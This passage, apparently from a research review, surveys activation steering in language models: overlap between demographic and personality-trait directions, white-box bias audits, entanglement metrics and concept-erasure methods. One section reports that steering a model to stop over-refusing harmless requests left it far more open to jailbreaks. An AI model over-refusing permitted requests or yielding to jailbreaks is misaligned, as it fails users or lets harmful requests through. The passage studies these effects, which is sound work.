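Unrelated concepts therefore make a better baseline than random vectors. A researcher can build directions in the same way for perhaps 50 contrasts with no obvious link to the trait, such as owning a bicycle or owning a boat, and calculate each direction's cosine with the trait direction. If these cosines have a standard deviation of 0.12 (an invented figure), a group cosine of 0.3 is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, which is suggestive but no longer very large.

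Sampling noise also limits how high a measured cosine can be. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built the same direction twice in Qwen3-32B, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.969 with English prompts and 0.886 with Swahili prompts. If r₁ is the cosine between repeated versions of one direction and r₂ is the same measure for another, noise multiplies the cosine between the two directions by about √(r₁r₂). If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.9, a true cosine of 0.33 would be measured as about 0.30.

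The Swahili direction had a cosine of only 0.378 with the English direction, much lower than noise would explain, while the Spanish direction had a cosine of 0.911. Yoo and colleagues studied the model's assistant persona, but their result is a reason not to assume that a group direction built in English will fit other languages.

A vector can affect a trait even when its cosine with the trait's direction is near zero. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, every role vector had a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17 with a standard sycophancy vector. Yet steering with some of the role vectors changed sycophancy about as much as steering with the standard one. The model may represent sycophancy in several ways, with any single direction capturing only some of them.

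### Overlap between personality traits

Most evidence on how trait directions overlap comes from the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues built a vector for each end of each dimension. Some pairs of vectors were far from orthogonal, though the researchers describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal.

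| Pair of traits | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

A cosine of 0.751 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees. Feng and colleagues attribute these values to associations in the training text, such as a stereotype that calm people are reliable. The model's usual manner could also explain some of them. Without steering, the model scored 96.1 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability, but 13.0 for nervousness and 2.8 for carelessness. The vectors for calm and dependable may therefore point towards its usual manner, and those for nervous and careless away from it. A vector built by comparing "an elderly woman" with no persona could also point away from the usual manner, and so align with carelessness even if the model had no stereotype about elderly women.

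The effects on behaviour were smaller than one might expect from the cosines. Steering towards nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4, or 18% as much. In another test, Feng and colleagues kept the steering towards "outgoing" constant and varied the steering towards "compassionate". Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, which they take as evidence that the traits are independent. But agreeableness started close to its maximum and changed by at most 7.4 points, so any side effect on extraversion would have been hard to detect.

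### What happens when researchers remove the overlap

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether removing the geometric overlap also stops one trait from affecting another. They steered Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model of similar size towards and away from each of the Big Five. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5, and the effect of steering was the difference in scores between the two directions. The researchers then repeated this with vectors adjusted in five ways. The strictest adjustment, symmetric orthogonalisation, puts every pair of vectors at right angles while changing them all as little as possible.

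The table gives the results for Llama before and after this adjustment.

| Steered trait | Effect on that trait, before | Largest effect on another trait, before | Effect on that trait, after | Largest effect on another trait, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
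| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 |

The cosines fell to almost zero, but the side effects remained nearly as large as the intended effects. The Mistral model also showed large side effects, although steering barely changed its neuroticism.

Part of the explanation is probably that symmetric orthogonalisation puts the new vectors at right angles to each other, but not to the original ones. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a cosine of 0.682 between openness and extraversion, which is an angle of 47 degrees. If these were the only two vectors, the method would turn each one 21.5 degrees away from the other. The new openness vector would then be 68.5 degrees from the original extraversion vector, a cosine of 0.37, which is more than half of the original value.

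For a group and a trait, it is therefore better to remove the trait component from the group direction and leave the trait direction unchanged. Bhandari and colleagues also tried a sequential version of this, in which each trait vector loses its overlap with the vectors before it. In Llama, the largest side effect of steering agreeableness was 1.9, compared with 3.1 for the symmetric method, but the intended effect also fell from 3.7 to 2.7. For neuroticism, the largest side effect was still 3.4. This suggests that overlap between the vectors explains only part of the side effects, and that later layers can reintroduce other traits.

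The scoring may exaggerate the side effects, because a judge might raise several scores in response to one change in tone. A cheerful reply, for example, can look open, outgoing, agreeable and calm. The steering was also strong, since an effect of 3 is close to the maximum difference of 4. Weaker steering might separate the traits better.

It is unclear how much harm orthogonalisation does. Bhandari and colleagues found that it left steering strength mostly unchanged but made the text less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering upwards and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering downwards, though the figures without orthogonalisation came from the group's earlier paper. That paper found that strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering.

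Warmth has also been hard to isolate. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm. Removing the sycophancy component from the warmth vector did not prevent this. Warmth still fell when the researchers steered towards warmth and away from sycophancy at the same time.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training the Big Five probes one after another, each on activations already steered using the earlier probes. The resulting vectors were close to orthogonal, and the traits interfered less with one another. This may help because each new probe learns which features still identify its trait after the earlier steering, whereas orthogonalisation only adjusts vectors learned without any steering. The equivalent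 for a group and a trait would be to steer along the trait direction first, then build the group direction from the shifted activations.

### Ages and family roles in the Assistant Axis study

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, come closest to having both group and trait directions in the same models. They built vectors for 275 roles and 240 traits in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. A judge model checked whether the model was playing the role in each answer. The role vector was the average activation over the answers that passed. The trait vectors came from the persona-vector method.

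The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model's default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. It closely matches the main dimension along which the roles differ, which has evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The traits have a similar main dimension, which in Qwen runs from calm and conscientious to mercurial and edgy. This supports the idea that calm and dependable overlap partly because both describe the default assistant.

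Most of the named roles are occupations or fantastical beings, but some involve age or family, such as teenager and caregiver. The 30 roles that Yoo and colleagues sampled from the list also include elder and parent. None of these four roles is purely demographic. "Elder" can mean a respected authority as well as an old person, and "caregiver" implies warmth.

Lu and colleagues looked for further dimensions along which the roles vary. On the second of these, the teenager was among the five most extreme roles in both Qwen and Llama. Its neighbours in Llama were the amateur, the fool, the comedian and the procrastinator. This may reflect a stereotype of incompetence, but the opposite end held collective beings such as the swarm and the hive, so the teenager may be there only because teenagers talk like ordinary individuals. In Gemma, the teenager appeared beside the teacher and the tutor on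 a different dimension. In Qwen, the caregiver was close to the counselor and the healer, as its definition suggests. Two roles can be at the same end of one dimension and differ on all the others, so these lists can't replace a cosine between the teenager vector and a competence vector. Lu and colleagues report trait comparisons with the assistant, not with individual roles.

### Measuring the cosine between a group and a trait

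No published study appears to report cosines between directions for demographic groups and directions for personality traits. The existing recipes are enough to measure them:

1. Choose an open model and a few contrasts between groups, such as women and men or 75-year-olds and 25-year-olds. Add about 50 unrelated contrasts as a baseline.
2. Build all these directions from balanced texts, using the same layer and the same token positions. Build each one twice from separate halves of the texts.
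3. Build directions for warmth, competence and any other trait of interest at that layer, and check that the texts behind them don't favour a group.
4. Calculate the cosine of each contrast with each trait, and see where the group contrasts fall among the unrelated ones.
5. Repeat with new wording, at other layers and in a second model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the age contrast has a cosine of −0.22 with competence, that unrelated contrasts range from −0.10 to 0.12, and that repeated versions of each direction have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. Correcting for noise changes −0.22 to about −0.24, which is well outside the range for unrelated contrasts. This would be good evidence that the model encodes an association between old age and incompetence at that layer, though only steering or ablation could show whether the model's answers depend on that association.

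Age is a good group to start with because people stereotype older adults as warm but less competent, which predicts a positive sign for warmth and a negative sign for competence. A general difference in tone between the two sets of texts would more likely move both traits in the same direction.

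## Steering along a direction and recording what else changes

Steering a model along the age direction tests whether its answers depend on that direction. Steering usually changes other behaviours too, and the researcher will only learn about the ones they measure.

### How a steering audit works

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), Cyberey, Ji and Evans used steering to test whether models rely on gender or race when making decisions about people. The usual black-box test changes the group in the prompt and compares the answers. Their white-box test removes explicit mentions of the group from the prompt (a loan applicant's gender becomes "unknown") and changes the group inside the model by steering.

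At one layer, they replace the activation h of every token with

h′ = h − ρv + λkv, where ρ = (h − h₀)·v.

Here v is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and h₀ is the average activation of neutral sentences. The reading ρ is how far the activation already lies towards the female end, so subtracting ρv resets the activation to a neutral point. Adding λkv then moves it a chosen distance towards the female end if λ is positive, or the male end if λ is negative.

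The constant k makes λ mean roughly the same thing in every model. Suppose a model's strongly gendered sentences have readings from −8 to 8, and its probability of "female" minus its probability of "male" runs from −0.8 to 0.8 over the same sentences. Then k = 16/1.6 = 10, and λ = 1 corresponds to a sentence the model is certain describes a woman.

The reset matters because applications differ in how gendered they are before steering. If one has a reading of 3 and another −2, ordinary steering with k = 10 and λ = −0.4 takes them to −1 and −6. With the reset, both end up at −4.

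The researchers vary λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, record the output at each of the 11 settings and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the model's sensitivity to gender. If the probability of a "bad credit" verdict falls steadily from 42% at λ = −1 to 32% at λ = 1, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ. An auditor has to decide beforehand how small a slope counts as negligible.

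A slope can miss some effects. If the conviction rate is 60% at both ends of the steering range and 50% in the middle, the slope is zero even though race affects the rate. Plotting all the points would reveal the dip. Steering every token also changes everyone in the text. This makes little difference when the prompt describes one applicant, but the method would need changes for a text that compares a man with a woman.

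### Four simulated decisions

The audit covered four tasks:

- In a criminal trial, the only evidence is something the defendant said, written in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. The model chooses between conviction and acquittal, and in a separate test between life imprisonment and death.
- In credit scoring, the model rates 1,000 profiles of German loan applicants as good or bad risks.
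- In university admissions, it sees an applicant's first name, grades, activities and number of strong recommendation letters.
- In medicine, it answers exam questions about patients whose gender or ethnicity should not affect the answer.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, plus one specialised model each for law, finance and medicine. They built the directions with the weighted recipe, using gendered sentences written by ChatGPT for the gender direction and texts in the two dialects for the race direction.

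In admissions and medicine, both methods measured little bias, with most gaps below one percentage point. The researchers included these tasks partly to check that steering doesn't indicate bias in every task. The methods differed more in the other two tasks. Saul-7B, the legal model, convicted speakers of African American Language between 2.5 and 3 percentage points more often than speakers of White Mainstream English, but its slope along the race direction was about 20. In credit scoring, stating the applicant's gender changed Llama's verdicts by less than one point, while steering gave a slope of −5.1, meaning lower predicted risk for women.

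The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. The prompt test gives the difference between two groups, whereas the slope gives the change per unit of λ. The whole sweep covers two units, so Saul's fitted conviction rate rises by about 39 points from the White end to the Black end, but few real statements by defendants would move the activations that far. Steering is best read as a stress test of how strongly a decision would respond if the model represented someone's race with certainty. That response may be much larger than the difference in how the model treats people in practice.

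### Why stated race and steered race disagreed

The researchers repeated the trial task with the defendant's race stated outright, as in "A black man". They also built a second race direction from texts in which people wrote once as themselves and once as someone of another race. The table shows the effects on conviction rates in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

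| Model | Dialect in the prompt | Race stated in the prompt | Steering, dialect direction | Steering, identity direction | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 | 0.58 |

Naming a defendant as Black made conviction less likely in all four models, while steering towards the Black end made it more likely.

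The researchers attribute the conflict between the two prompt tests to how the models classify dialect. The models often assigned a sentence to a different group from the one on its label, so a comparison between labels mixes sentences the model classifies as Black with sentences it doesn't. The steering direction avoids this problem because the weighted recipe sorts sentences by the model's classification. The explanation fits the difference between the dialect and steering results well, but it is less convincing for stated race, because a model is unlikely to misclassify "A black man".

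Another likely reason is that chat training has taught these models to avoid seeming prejudiced when a prompt names a minority group. This fits the admissions results, where stating race along with the applicant's name favoured Black applicants in all three general models, by 0.7 to 3.2 points, whereas steering in Ministral slightly favoured White ones. If this is right, the prompt test measures a trained reaction to explicit mentions of race, and steering measures associations that remain when the prompt doesn't mention it. Rerunning the prompts on versions of the same models from before chat training would test this, since the reversal should shrink or disappear.

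The two steering directions agree well in the three general models, which is reassuring because they came from very different texts. For Saul, however, one slope is more than four times the other. The researchers attribute this to the two directions coming from different layers with different scales, which also makes the cosine of 0.58 hard to interpret. Saul's slope is therefore the least stable number in the audit as well as the most striking, though it is positive for both directions.

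### Reliance on gender or on the traits packed into it

The stereotyped sentences used to derive the gender direction probably also add traits such as gentleness to it. The researchers intended the direction to include such learned associations as well as explicit words for men and women, because a model can discriminate through either.

But a contaminated direction makes the slope ambiguous. Take the earlier example, g + 0.6t, where g is gender and t is a trait. Scaled to length 1, it becomes 0.86g + 0.51t. Suppose the model's credit decision depends on the trait but not on gender, with w·t = 0.4 and w·g = 0. Steering along the mixed direction still changes the decision by 0.51 × 0.4, or about 0.2, per unit, and the auditor would wrongly report that the decision relies on gender.

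The researchers' main reply is a test with first names from US birth records. They measured where each name fell on the gender direction. These positions correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of babies with that name who were girls, so the direction does track gender in the real world. They then inserted the names into the loan applications without stating a gender. The table gives the change in the "bad credit" rate for women compared with men or, for steering, the slope.

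| Model | Gender stated | Steering, main direction | Steering, second direction | Names almost exclusive to one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

In Qwen, all the methods gave values between about −0.9 and −1.8. In Llama and Fin-Llama3, strongly gendered names produced a gap much closer to the steering result than stating the gender did. In Fin-Llama3, the gap from names also had the same sign as the steering result, unlike the gap from stating the gender. This is good evidence that steering can reveal a bias that ordinary text also triggers.

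The size of the match is less certain. Llama's gap fell from −4.26 to −1.26 when the researchers also included names for which up to about 10% of bearers were the other gender. Such a small change in how gendered the names are shouldn't matter that much, so the most gendered names may also differ in other ways, such as ethnic origin. The names also don't separate gender from traits, since "Abby" may suggest both a woman and a careful borrower.

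Another check asked whether steering disturbed the model's use of legitimate information. For each item in the application, the researchers calculated the first-order Sobol' index,

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y),

which is the share of the variation in the output y that the item x accounts for on its own. In Llama, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any gender information, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with names. Across the four models, steering shifted the five largest indices by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 for names. The admissions task showed somewhat larger shifts. Ministral's index for grades fell from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59 under steering.

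This shows that steering left the model's use of the financial facts mostly intact, but it can't rule out a trait hidden in the direction. If the direction contains carefulness and steering lowers every applicant's predicted risk by five points, neither variance in the formula changes, so the index stays the same.

The audit therefore measures reliance on gender as the model and the source texts jointly define it. That may be enough for a bank that wants to know whether its system might treat women differently, since real applications contain the same associations. But someone asking whether gender and carefulness can be separated would have to rebuild the direction from balanced sentences and rerun the sweep. If the slope stays about the same, the traits in the texts weren't responsible for it.

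With a balanced direction, the same sweep can test for entanglement if the researcher replaces the loan decision with a trait rating, such as how careful an employee seems from a fixed work record that doesn't give their age. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rating falls steadily from 4.1 out of 5 at the young end of the age direction to 3.5 at the old end, a slope of −0.3. If random directions of the same length give slopes between −0.05 and 0.05, the result shows that moving the age concept changes the model's judgment of a trait.

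### Anthropic's experiment with bias features

Researchers have used steering to reduce bias as well as to find it, as the audit did. One of the first systematic studies of steering to reduce bias was Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several generations old. Anthropic chose 29 features from the millions in a sparse autoencoder and added each one to the model's activations at various strengths. Most of the 29 related to social groups, discrimination, neutrality or politics.

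It measured bias with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of bias. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype about age.

Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's scores on general knowledge and medical questions. Beyond that range, accuracy dropped sharply for all 29 features. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example with a feature for awareness of gender bias, in which the model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "she" and one with "he". At a factor of 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has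 historically been a female profession. At 12, it ignored the request and discussed men in primary teaching.

Turning up this feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, the opposite of what its label might suggest. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, so the off-target effect was larger. Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the text that activates it and may not predict how the feature affects the output.

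Political features behaved similarly. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9 points. Prompting had much the same effect. When prompted to generally support abortion rights, the model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time, compared with 51% when prompted to generally oppose abortion. Steering may therefore be exposing a link between opinions that the model learned from its training text, and a better steering method alone might not remove it.

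Turning up either of two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories. Steering "multiple perspectives" by a factor of 5 lowered the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. However, the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, possibly because it made the model answer "unknown" more often, even when the text gave the answer. Separately scoring the questions that the text answers would show whether this happened.

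Some of the smaller shifts are probably noise, because Anthropic estimated each probability from ten sampled answers and 29 features with nine bias categories give 261 comparisons. The results also may not carry over to group directions built by subtracting averages, since these differ from features that respond to a group.

### A single score for side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, proposed a way to summarise off-target effects, which they call entanglement. If y is the model's score on a dataset before steering, y′ is its score afterwards, and n is the number of datasets outside the area that the researchers meant to change, then

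entanglement = √( Σ(y′ − y)² / n ).

Suppose steering against age bias shifts four other scores by +2, −6, 0 and +10 percentage points. The root-mean-square shift is √((4 + 36 + 0 + 100) / 4) ≈ 5.9 points. The plain average is only 1.5 points, because the drop of 6 cancels half of the total rise of 12.

Squaring also has drawbacks. The score is higher for one shift of 10 than for two shifts of 5, and it does not distinguish improvements from harm. It also can't fall below zero, so random variation always pushes it up. Each score should therefore come with the individual shifts and a comparison value, such as the score from steering along random directions.

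Siu and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 17 datasets in seven areas, including reasoning, hallucination, social behaviour, and moral and political judgment. They steered the models to give more harmful answers, hallucinate less or show less bias. For bias, they used BBQ and a task in which the model had to agree or disagree with toxic statements about demographic groups.

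Three of the five methods they compared build a direction by subtracting average activations. DIM removes this direction throughout the model, ACE removes it at one layer and then restores a baseline amount, and CAA adds it to the tokens after the prompt. The other two methods, PCA and LAT, add the main axis of variation in the activations or in the differences between pairs of them.

Side effects were largest for social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and for moral and political judgment. The highest average entanglement for any area was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other models. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% throughout. This is worrying for anyone who checks only exam scores after steering, because those scores are the least likely to change.

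The size of the test sets may exaggerate the contrast. Each of the social datasets has about 110 prompts. If 20 answers flip at random, the score typically moves by about √20/110, or 4 percentage points. The same rate of flipping on 1,000 prompts typically moves it by about 1.3 points. The researchers tested individual changes for statistical significance, but the entanglement score includes every shift, significant or not.

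Steering against bias improved the bias scores by less than 20%, perhaps because the models already did well. It also changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. In one version of the experiment, lowering Qwen's bias on BBQ could make it worse at rejecting toxic statements, so improving one measure of demographic bias can worsen another.

To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divided the improvement in the target by the entanglement. The table gives this ratio for bias steering.

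| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| LAT | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |
| ACE | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| PCA | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
| CAA | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |

DIM was the most consistent. LAT had the two highest ratios, but its improvements were small, and a method that improves the target only slightly can have a high ratio if its side effects are even smaller. Since entanglement is never negative, a negative ratio means that the bias score got worse. The paper instead describes negative ratios as cases where entanglement grew more than the target improved.

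By default, the researchers rejected any direction that changed the model too much on ordinary instructions. They measured the change as the KL divergence between next-token probabilities with and without steering, and set the limit at 0.1. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when the prompt resembled those used to build the direction. This worked well for harmful requests but poorly for bias, probably because questions about people look much like any other prompt. Steering against stereotypes in a deployed assistant would have the same problem, since nearly any conversation can mention an older person or a woman.

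### Three kinds of specificity

An entanglement score gives equal weight to a change in political opinions and a change in age recognition. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives a way to decide which side effects matter most. It distinguishes efficacy (whether steering changes the intended behaviour) from specificity (whether it leaves everything else alone), and divides specificity into three kinds.

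The paper's own example is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests, such as one asking how to make a prop knife for a play. The last column applies the same scheme to a model that treats older people as incompetent.

| | What must stay the same | Refusal of harmless requests | Stereotype of older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General specificity | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Exam questions and maths problems | The same |
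| Control specificity | Behaviour closely related to the target | Refusal of harmful requests | Recognition of a stated age and use of facts about the person |
| Robust specificity | The same related behaviour in unfamiliar conditions | Refusal when the prompt tries to trick the model | The same when names, hobbies or another language signal age |

For each kind, they subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score. In Llama 8B, steering along a difference of averages raised compliance with harmless requests from 0.84 to 0.92 on one test set, while the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93. The method looks reasonably safe on these two measurements, but with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) in front of the same harmful requests, the safety score fell from 0.55 to 0.27.

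This happened even though the examples used to build the direction included refusals of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé also tried making the steering direction orthogonal to the direction for genuine refusal. This did only slightly better in Llama, where the score under jailbreaks fell to 0.30. In Qwen 7B, it raised the ordinary safety score from 0.88 to 0.93 but lowered the score under jailbreaks from 0.60 to 0.48. Removing the overlap between two directions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep the related behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

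Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks, of which only two had checked control specificity and none had checked robust specificity. Goyal and Daumé's own experiments concern refusal and hallucination, so they don't directly test demographic groups. But even without steering, different cues for the same group produce different answers, which is a good reason to expect a correction tuned on one cue to fail on others. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) tuned eight steering vectors on BBQ, each for one type of social bias, and found a similar drop in the intended effect on other benchmarks. Bias scores improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third.

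### What an overall bias score can hide

A bias score can also improve for the wrong reason. Suppose a model completes "My grandmother is..." with a stereotypical word such as "forgetful" 50% of the time, a word that contradicts the stereotype, such as "sharp", 30% of the time, and an unrelated word such as "outside" 20% of the time. A common kind of score is the stereotypical share of the answers, excluding the unrelated ones, which here is 50/80, or 62.5%.

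Suppose that steering changes the three shares to 50%, 45% and 5%. The model still calls the grandmother forgetful as often as before, but the score falls to 50/95, or 52.6%, which looks like a large reduction in bias. Steering has only replaced unrelated answers with answers that contradict the stereotype. The score would also have been 52.6% if steering had lowered the stereotypical share to 33.3% and left the contradicting share at 30%.

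*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering against social bias had different effects depending on how a model was trained. In base models, which have had only their initial training on text, it suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In models with further training, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores hid the difference. Deployed chatbots nearly always have further training, so a result from a base model may be weak evidence of how steering would affect a chatbot.

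The researchers suggest that further training makes activations cluster around fewer directions, so steering along one direction changes more behaviours at once. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which behaviours share a small set of directions, so steering one behaviour also changes others. Neither account predicts which unrelated behaviours will change, so anyone steering a model still has to measure them.

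An average over groups can hide changes in the same way. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that attempts to reduce a single kind of bias could raise or lower others, and that religion was especially closely connected to other categories. The effects were often asymmetric, like those that Ong and colleagues found for assistant behaviours. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trains three models to reduce gender bias alone and compares their fairness on nine attributes before and after, a design that is easy to copy.

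*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) concludes that steering a model's persona moves bias around without reducing it. The study also compares the resulting changes in other personality traits with how those traits vary together in people, since a change in one trait might reasonably come with a change in another. A side effect that matches the human pattern may be acceptable in a simulated survey respondent, but it would still be unwelcome in a system that rates job applicants.

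### What to record in every steering run

Steering a model in any direction can disturb it, so researchers first need to establish how much of the disturbance is specific to the concept. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports this comparison for a small model steered to rely on a supplied text. At a steering strength of 20, the concept direction changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.076, and a random direction of matched size changed them by 0.041. Across five strengths, the random direction produced 54% to 60% as much change as the concept direction. Steering along the concept direction also lowered general-knowledge accuracy on 1,000 questions from 42.3% to 40.0%, about one standard error. The random direction had a comparable effect, and without that comparison a researcher might have attributed the drop to the concept.

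A useful record of a steering run on a group direction would include:

1. The texts and recipe behind the direction, the layer and tokens that the researcher steered, and whether activations were first reset to neutral.
2. The intended outcome at every strength, in both directions and at zero, with the same sweep for several random directions of equal length.
3. The KL divergence on ordinary prompts, fluency, exam accuracy and the share of invalid answers. Siu and colleagues found so many invalid answers to political questions that they switched to comparing the probabilities of the permitted options.
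4. Recognition of a stated group, and accuracy on questions that the text answers. A lower bias score means little if the model has stopped noticing that someone is 75.
5. Each trait and each other demographic group separately, with the sign of the change, the number of prompts and a margin of error. The entanglement score can summarise these figures but shouldn't replace them.
6. Stereotypical, counter-stereotypical and unrelated answers as separate counts.
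7. The same measurements with different cues, wordings and, if the system will need them, languages.
8. A sample of complete answers to identical prompts before and after steering. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search for differences in such pairs, with a correction that limits the share of false discoveries. It can pick up changes that nobody thought to put on a list.

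## Separating the stereotype from recognition of the group

A lower bias score after steering can mean that the model no longer applies a stereotype, or that it no longer detects the group. Either may be what the user wants. Erasing the group signal makes the model treat a man and a woman with the same record alike. Removing only the stereotype leaves the model able to identify someone as a woman, but stops it from inferring that she is therefore careless.

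*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) similarly distinguishes two goals. In demographic-invariant generation, the output stays about the same when only the group in the prompt changes. In stereotype-free inference, the model favours no group when it infers who a "nurse" or "CEO" is. A model can meet one goal without meeting the other. For example, a hiring system could score men and women identically and still refer to every unnamed nurse as "she".

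### When to erase the group and when to keep it

Erasure suits decisions that should never depend on the group. For example, an employer screening résumés doesn't need to know an applicant's race, so losing that information doesn't make the screening worse.

Translation can require a model to infer gender from a name. To put "Andrea is happy" into French, it has to choose between a masculine and a feminine adjective, and Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's in the United States. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, warn that overly aggressive removal could stop a model from identifying minority names in translation or searches. The law also sometimes distinguishes between groups. Wang and colleagues give the example of the US military draft, and find that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire on such questions.

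A wrong answer to one of these questions doesn't prove that the model has lost the group concept. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on treating everyone equally because that rule is simpler. It tested prompts that have the model identify the relevant differences before deciding, and these did significantly better than one-step prompts across four benchmarks and ten models. Recognition therefore needs a separate test from any decision that depends on it.

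Deleting names and pronouns from text removes identity cues unevenly. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), classifiers recovered identity labels from complete stories almost perfectly. Deleting names and direct gender terms lowered the AUC by 0.230 to 0.365 in English, but by only 0.003 to 0.037 in French, probably partly because French adjectives and participles often agree with a person's gender.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that the standard linear methods for erasing the group from a model's activations protect only against linear probes, and that a nonlinear classifier can still recover the group. They train one network to compress each activation into a code statistically independent of the group, and a second to rebuild the activation from the code and the group label. If the second network rebuilds the activation perfectly,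 the code has lost only the information about the group.

Their proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group, which is rarely true of text about people. If 90% of the nurses in a dataset are women, guessing that a nurse is a woman will be right 90% of the time, so erasing gender completely would also erase some information about occupation. But this limits only what information an activation can contain. A model could keep the occupation and never use what it implies about gender, so the limit doesn't make the stereotype inseparable from the group in the model's behaviour.

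### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a method called affine concept editing to neutralise race and gender in hiring decisions. At each layer, they

1. averaged the activations for each group, such as White and Black people, over a set of invented decision scenarios
2. subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave a direction u
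3. measured where the two group averages fall along u and took the midpoint, b
4. moved every activation v to that midpoint while the model ran, by replacing it with v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the group averages project to 3 and 1, so b = 2. An applicant's activation that projects to 3.4 moves down by 1.4, and one that projects to 0.7 moves up by 1.3. Every applicant's activation then projects to 2.

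Plain ablation also gives everyone the same reading, but it sets that reading to 0, outside the normal range of both groups. In early trials it worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this failure is linked to Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations. If the group averages were 103 and 101, moving to the midpoint would shift each by 1, while ablation would shift them by 103 and 101, at every layer and every token. Most of what ablation removed would then be an offset shared by both groups, which later layers may rely on.

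The edit doesn't fully erase the group, even for a linear probe. Dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the line between the two averages. If the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, u points along (2, 1). After the readings along u are equalised, the averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8), which a new probe could detect. This matches the stated aim of neutralising the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts.

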